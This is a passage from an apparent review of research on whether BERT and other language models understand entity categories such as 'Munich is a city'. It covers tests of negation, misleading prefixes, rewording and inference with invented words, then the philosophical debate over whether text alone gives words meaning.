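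None of the seven models fills blanks, but BERT does, and it has the same kind of feed-forward networks, so the procedure could be run on it with few changes. The search would have to cover all the pieces of a name, because in BERT the first piece can also draw on the later ones. The next step would be to suppress a candidate neuron for Munich and see whether "city" becomes less probable in "Munich is a [MASK]." Guo, Mao and Guo traced factual recall in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that also fills blanks, mainly to the name's position in the early layers, which gives some reason to expect a positive result. These studies do not establish whether a masked model has neurons for a whole category, such as places.

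| Evidence | What a positive result establishes | What it can't establish | What a negative result may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted words | The name changes the model's output in the way its category would | Whether the cause is learned facts or spelling, unless invented names score lower | The template or word list failed to bring the distinction out |
| Trained probes | The category can be recovered from a vector, if new names and a spelling baseline rule out other explanations | Whether the model uses it to predict words | The vector holds the category in a form that this probe can't read |
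| Interventions | Changing the stored information changes the predicted words | That the model normally works this way, if the change also did other damage | The model has the information in more than one place, or doesn't use it for this prompt |

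## Whether the right words show understanding

BERT-large's most probable word in "Munich is a [MASK]." is "city". To conclude that BERT understands that Munich is a city, one has to accept several further claims, and each can fail on its own:

- The prediction comes from what BERT learned about Munich, rather than from the template or the spelling of the name.
- BERT groups Munich with other cities however the sentence is worded.
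- BERT responds to what the sentence asserts, so adding "not" changes the answer and adding an irrelevant word doesn't.
- BERT can use the category to draw conclusions.
- "Munich" and "city" mean something to BERT.

Researchers check for guesswork by hiding the name or inventing names. Between 2019 and 2023, they also tested how masked models handle negation, distraction, rewording and inference. Whether the words mean anything to a model depends partly on what meaning is, which linguists and philosophers dispute.

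### Why the predictions count for something

A model with a category for cities would predict city words for hundreds of city names and different words for people, across several templates. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested ordinary nouns in sentences like "A robin is a [MASK]" and found that the right category was among the top five predictions of both BERT-base and BERT-large for each of 18 nouns. The category came first for only 39% of the nouns with BERT-base and 44% with BERT-large, but in every miss the model had repeated the noun, as in "a daisy is a daisy".

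Wrong answers are weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 wordings for 38 of the LAMA relations and let each model choose only among the answers that occur for the relation. BERT-large got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's own wording and 65.7% right with at least one of the wordings. Using only LAMA's templates would have missed about a quarter of the facts that the model got right with some wording.

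BERT may have learned fewer than 65.7% of these facts, because trying more wordings also gives it more chances to guess correctly. Elazar and colleagues took the remaining third as evidence that BERT doesn't store a large part of the facts.

The lower-bound argument could be used to excuse every failure, since there is always another prompt to try. It becomes testable when researchers can locate the seemingly missing ability inside the model. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, did this for next-word models that often answer negated questions wrongly. They found internal components that process the negation correctly, and attention in the late layers that favours simple shortcuts. Switching off that attention greatly improved the answers.

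### Adding "not"

According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), understanding a negated sentence requires recognising the negating word and working out which part of the sentence it affects. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested whether BERT does either by inserting "not" or a similar word into LAMA's prompts. BERT's top answer was "dog" for both "A beagle is a type of [MASK]" and "A beagle is not a type of [MASK]", and the log probability of "dog" fell only from −0.1 to −0.2.

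The table compares BERT-large's predictions with and without the negation. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that "not" left the ranking of the predicted words unchanged.

| Facts | Number | Same top word | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subject has its own answer, such as capitals | 937 | 22.7% | 0.47 |
| Many subjects share an answer | 20,006 | 45.0% | 0.85 |
| Many subjects and many answers | 13,096 | 54.2% | 0.89 |
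| Everyday knowledge, such as what birds can do | 2,996 | 31.3% | 0.89 |

BERT-large therefore changed its top word about half the time or more, but for most facts the rest of the ranking hardly changed. Some of the repeated answers are also harmless. If BERT wrongly guesses Rome as someone's birthplace, "was not born in Rome" is true. Some changes were also correct, as when "Lexus is not owned by [MASK]" produced Ferrari, Fiat and BMW in place of Toyota.

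Kassner and Schütze also compared pairs of prompts about different subjects with different answers, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. Replacing the name generally changed BERT's ranking of possible answers more than reversing the sentence's meaning by negating it.

In Ettinger's stricter test, BERT had to give a higher probability to the ending that makes the sentence true, for example when choosing between "bird" and "tree" for "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". Ettinger added 16 items from a study of how people read negation, some chosen to sound natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and others to sound less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". The table shows how often BERT preferred the true ending.

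| Sentences | BERT-base, positive | BERT-base, negated | BERT-large, positive | BERT-large, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple categories | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Natural | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Less natural | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

According to Ettinger, the scores on natural sentences are good because such sentences are more common in the training data. The scores on natural and less natural sentences are each based on only a few examples, but the 0% for simple categories leaves little doubt.

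BERT can score zero there because its link between robins and birds is strong enough to outweigh "not". *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) also raises the possibility that a stored fact takes precedence over the negation. It describes a 2022 test by Gubelmann and Handschuh that avoids stored facts by supplying the information in a first sentence. Negating the second sentence then makes one particular word impossible at the blank. The negation affected some models more than others.

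The human studies behind Ettinger's test also complicate the comparison with people. The N400 is an electrical brain response, about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, that reflects how expected the word was. In a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, it showed that people also found "bird" the more expected ending for "A robin is not a". People know that a robin is a bird, so a reader's quick expectation can ignore "not" even when the reader understands the sentence. BERT's prediction may be closer to that quick expectation than to a considered judgment.

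Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT sees too few negated sentences in training. To test this, they trained a BERT from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences about 200 subjects. If "x is good" was true, so was "x is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, they left out either all the positive or all the negative sentences, so that BERT would have to work out the missing ones. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of the missing ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it judged every unseen sentence correctly. BERT can therefore learn negation, but it did not do so by predicting hidden words, even from balanced text.

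### A misleading word before the prompt

Kassner and Schütze also put one misleading word in front of each prompt. For example, BERT-large completed "Talk? Birds can [MASK]" with "talk" instead of "fly". They used only facts that BERT-large had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The table gives the remaining accuracy on 7,034 facts where many subjects share an answer, with their examples for "Munich is located in [MASK]".

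| Word in front | Example | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 77.9% |
| The answer to another fact of the same kind | Somalia? | 51.7% |
| A wrong answer that BERT itself ranked high | Prussia? | 40.1% |
| The same wrong answer, then 20 short neutral sentences | Prussia? | 58.8% |

Adding a lone word with a question mark to a prompt can mislead BERT, though people would ignore it. Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT relies on something closer to shallow pattern matching than to recall. They acknowledge that this addition is unnatural, but give a more natural example that also misled BERT. The model completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of" with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

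The differences between the rows suggest that BERT has categories. "Dinosaurs?" did much less harm than "Somalia?", probably because a dinosaur can't be a location. BERT seems to keep to the right kind of answer but lose track of which one is correct. The corresponding prompt for testing people against places would be "Person? Munich is a [MASK]." The misleading word fits this blank, so "city" might lose to it. This nearly happened in the beagle example, where "Pigeon?" brought "pigeon" (log probability −1.4) almost level with "dog" (−1.3).

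### Rewording the prompt

If BERT has learned where someone was born, it should predict the same place after "was born in" and "is native to". For the Dutch politician Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly predicted Amsterdam with the first wording but predicted Madagascar with the second. Elazar and colleagues measured consistency by comparing every pair of wordings for a relation and calculating the share of pairs that produced the same answer. A relation with *n* wordings has n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

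| Model | Right with LAMA's wording | Consistent | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

Consistency alone proves little, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 100%. The measure in the last column is more demanding, and on it BERT-large scores only about six points higher than a rule that ignores the subject. BERT-large's consistency also varied widely between relations. It was 92% for capitals and 44% for who owns a company or product. The model was more consistent on facts it got right with at least one wording (65.2%) than on those it never got right (48.1%), as one would expect if it had learned the first group.

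Some of the inconsistency seems fixable. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further on three relations to make its predictions agree across wordings. On 25 other relations, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts it predicted correctly with every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%.

These tests provide little evidence about whether BERT still predicts the right kind of answer when a prompt is reworded, because the models could choose only among answers to the relation, which for birthplaces are all places. Davody and colleagues' eleven natural templates gave similar overall scores, but a model can get the same score with two templates while getting different names right. Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 cities right with each of three templates. It would get 40 right with all three if it always failed on the same cities, but only about 26 if its errors were independent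 (0.8³ is 0.51). Counting the names a model gets right with every template would show which is the case.

### Drawing conclusions about invented things

Knowing an entity's category lets you infer other facts about it. If Munich is a city, it is also a place. In *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether masked models recall categories and whether they can reason with them. They sampled 20 members from each of the 783 classes in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and ended up with 8,789 test items that ask for an entity's type.

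The prompts included "Lionel Messi is a [MASK]" and "Lionel Messi is a particular [MASK]". Wu and colleagues also tuned prompts much as OptiPrompt does, with three vectors and only ten examples. The model ranked the classes, and several could be right, since Messi is both a soccer player and a person. Class names can span several tokens, so Wu and colleagues tried several ways of combining the tokens' probabilities and reported the best for each model, which slightly inflates the scores. The baseline ranks the classes in the ten examples by how common they are, then ranks the rest at random. Scores are recall percentages.

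| Model | First guess, handwritten | First guess, tuned | Top five, handwritten | Top five, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| BERT-base, cased | 18.9 | 20.1 | 41.0 | 46.4 |
| BERT-base, uncased | 21.2 | 24.8 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| BERT-large, cased | 15.7 | 22.9 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 22.3 | 13.1 | 42.1 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6.6 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 41.1 |
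| RoBERTa-large | 9.0 | 8.7 | 39.1 | 22.4 |

First-guess scores ranged from 6.6 to 24.8, and several were below the baseline. The top-five scores are more impressive, because five guesses from 783 classes are unlikely to include the right one by chance. Larger models were not reliably better. The low first-guess scores are consistent with BERT's 80% on people in news articles, because that task had only three categories.

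Recall was better on some of the other relations. For predicting the broader class that contains a given class, the best model scored 37.9 on its first guess, against a baseline of 8.1. For predicting the kind of thing a relation points to, such as a team for "is a player at", the best score was 57.1, against a baseline of 10.7.

For reasoning, the prompt gives a fact about one thing and a general rule, then asks for the conclusion: "[X] is a person. Person is an animal. Therefore, [X] is a particular [MASK]." If [X] were Messi, BERT could answer from what it had read about him without using the premises at all. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the names with invented words. They didn't make up spellings, which might carry clues, but put new vectors directly into the model. Each lies at a fixed distance from the vector of [MASK], closer than any real word:

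d = α × (distance from [MASK] to the nearest real word), with α between 0 and 1

Wu and colleagues chose [MASK] as the starting point because it can replace any word anywhere in a sentence. BERT's training text contained nothing about these words, so a right answer has to come from the premises, from general rules that BERT has learned, or from the template's bias toward certain answers. They measured that bias by leaving out both premises.

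The tests covered six rules of inference, each with two premises. Each premise could be stated in the prompt, memorized by the model but not stated, or neither. A premise counted as memorized if it was in the half of premises for which the model had ranked the right answer highest in the recall tests.

The right answer usually ranked low when the model had neither premise. It ranked higher when the model remembered the premises, and highest when the prompt stated the general rule. But no combination came close to always ranking the right answer first. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have a limited understanding of the categories.

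Wu and colleagues doubt that all of the improvement comes from reasoning. "Person is an animal" contains the answer, "animal", so BERT could simply be repeating a word it has just seen, as it did with "talk". Consistent with this, BERT-base scored 23% to 49% lower when the rule expressed the answer in different words, depending on how the other premise was supplied. They attribute the drop to a failure to understand the reworded relation, but less copying would also lower the score.

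The gain from remembered premises is the better evidence of inference, because those premises don't appear in the prompt and copying can't explain it. But some of the gain may come from words such as "animal" that BERT ranks high in many prompts. Such a word would tend to count as remembered and would also rank high for an invented word.

Wu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which chose from 20 options. It found the right type for 70.2% of entities, against 42.6% for BERT-base on the same questions. In the reasoning test, the letters X and Y replaced the invented words, and the prompt always stated the specific fact. ChatGPT was right 97.1% of the time when the prompt also stated the general rule, 82.8% when it had to rely on having memorized the rule, and 13.5% when the rule was neither stated nor memorized. BERT-base reached 88.2% when the prompt stated both the fact and the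 rule, which means that much of its weakness in the main test came from having to rank every candidate.

### Negation and rewording in newer models

Newer models need their own tests because most are far larger than BERT, predict the next word and have been further trained to follow instructions. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" For each question a model answered correctly, they checked whether adding the negation changed its answer and whether the new answer was still of the right kind.

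| Model | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |

When a question was negated, the eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. One of the six source collections includes prompts like "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", and on that collection GPT-5.6 Luna changed 43.6% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 51.0%. These figures aren't comparable with BERT's, because the questions and scoring differ. Some of the repeats may occur because people rarely ask negated questions, such as what is not the capital of Spain.

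The six open models in the group repeated answers more often when they were more confident in them, which fits the idea that a strongly stored fact outweighs "not". When the answer changed, the new one was nearly always from the same category, such as one city in place of another. Yoon and colleagues traced this to separate parts of the network, some that weaken the original answer and others that support the whole category. They then trained Gemma 3 12B to move further from answers it was more confident in. On question collections it had not trained on, the share of changed answers rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. As with BERT, targeted training could supply much of the ability missing after ordinary training.

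The wording of a negation still matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on the same content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was expressed by a prefix such as "un-" or by the word "not". It also cites a 2026 audit of ethical decisions in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation.

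Masked models seem to handle rewording better with more training text, though the improvement is not steady. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compared RoBERTa models trained on between one million and 30 billion tokens and then tuned on the same reasoning questions. Accuracy and consistency both rose with every increase in training text. In Elazar and colleagues' test of facts, which involved no tuning, consistency fell from 37% at one million tokens to 30% at ten million, and reached 51% only at one billion. ModernBERT's answers probably still shift with the wording, since its confidence fell sharply in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* when averaged over five wordings.

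### Whether text alone can give words meaning

Even a model that passed all of these tests might not know what a city is. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it sees. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which concerns things outside language. Understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intention from it. In their view, a system can't learn to do this from text alone because text contains only the expressions.

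Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other asks for advice on building a coconut catapult, and later for help against a bear. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a stick and can't connect the words to them. They also imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does, and then asking it to run one.

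BERT's grouping of cities would not surprise Bender and Koller (2020), who accept that models trained on text learn which words resemble each other. They call this a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. On their account, BERT has linked the word "Munich" to the word "city", but couldn't pick Munich out on a map or in a photograph. Better scores on the negation and rewording tests wouldn't change this conclusion, because they base it on BERT being trained only on text, not on the errors it makes.

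Bender and Koller's argument applies most directly to a model like BERT before any further training. They allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures, or from examples labeled with how sentences relate. Several of the models that Yoon and colleagues tested also take images, so the argument doesn't apply to them in the same way.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus story is circular because it rests on the assumption that meaning depends on connecting words to objects. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is no object to point to. People also do not learn "postage stamp" from a complete set of examples. They would recognise a glass stamp because they know that one buys a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

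According to conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, and a link to objects is optional. Piantadosi and Hill add that text carries information about these relations because people's concepts shaped it. Whether a model has acquired them is then an empirical question that cannot be settled from its design or training data. One has to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

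Piantadosi and Hill would probably take the entity results as evidence of partial meaning. A model that connects Munich with mayors and suburbs, and groups it with Hamburg, has part of the concept. But under their theory, failures are also evidence that meaning is missing. They say that a symbol like AND means "and" only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. By that standard, BERT's "not" falls well short, and so does its concept of a bird, if part of having the concept is rejecting "a robin is not a bird". Unlike Bender and Koller, they would take better results on such tests as evidence of more meaning.

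Proper names are a hard case for a theory based on relations, because a name seems to stand for one particular thing. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) offer another account of how names refer. Many philosophers hold that a word refers to something because of the history of its use, whatever the speaker knows. Most people who mention the mathematician Peano know almost nothing about him, yet they refer to him. A model's "Munich" may refer to the city in the same way, because its training text came from people who were talking about the city. But Mandelkern and Linzen allow that the model may not grasp that history, in which case its words could refer to Munich without the model understanding anything about the city.

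*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) also separates the output from its producer. It argues that even n-gram models, which choose each word from counts of short word sequences, can produce meaningful text. If so, the meaningfulness of "Munich is a city" is not evidence that BERT understands the sentence when it fills in the blank.

In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the natural language processing researchers who answered agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.
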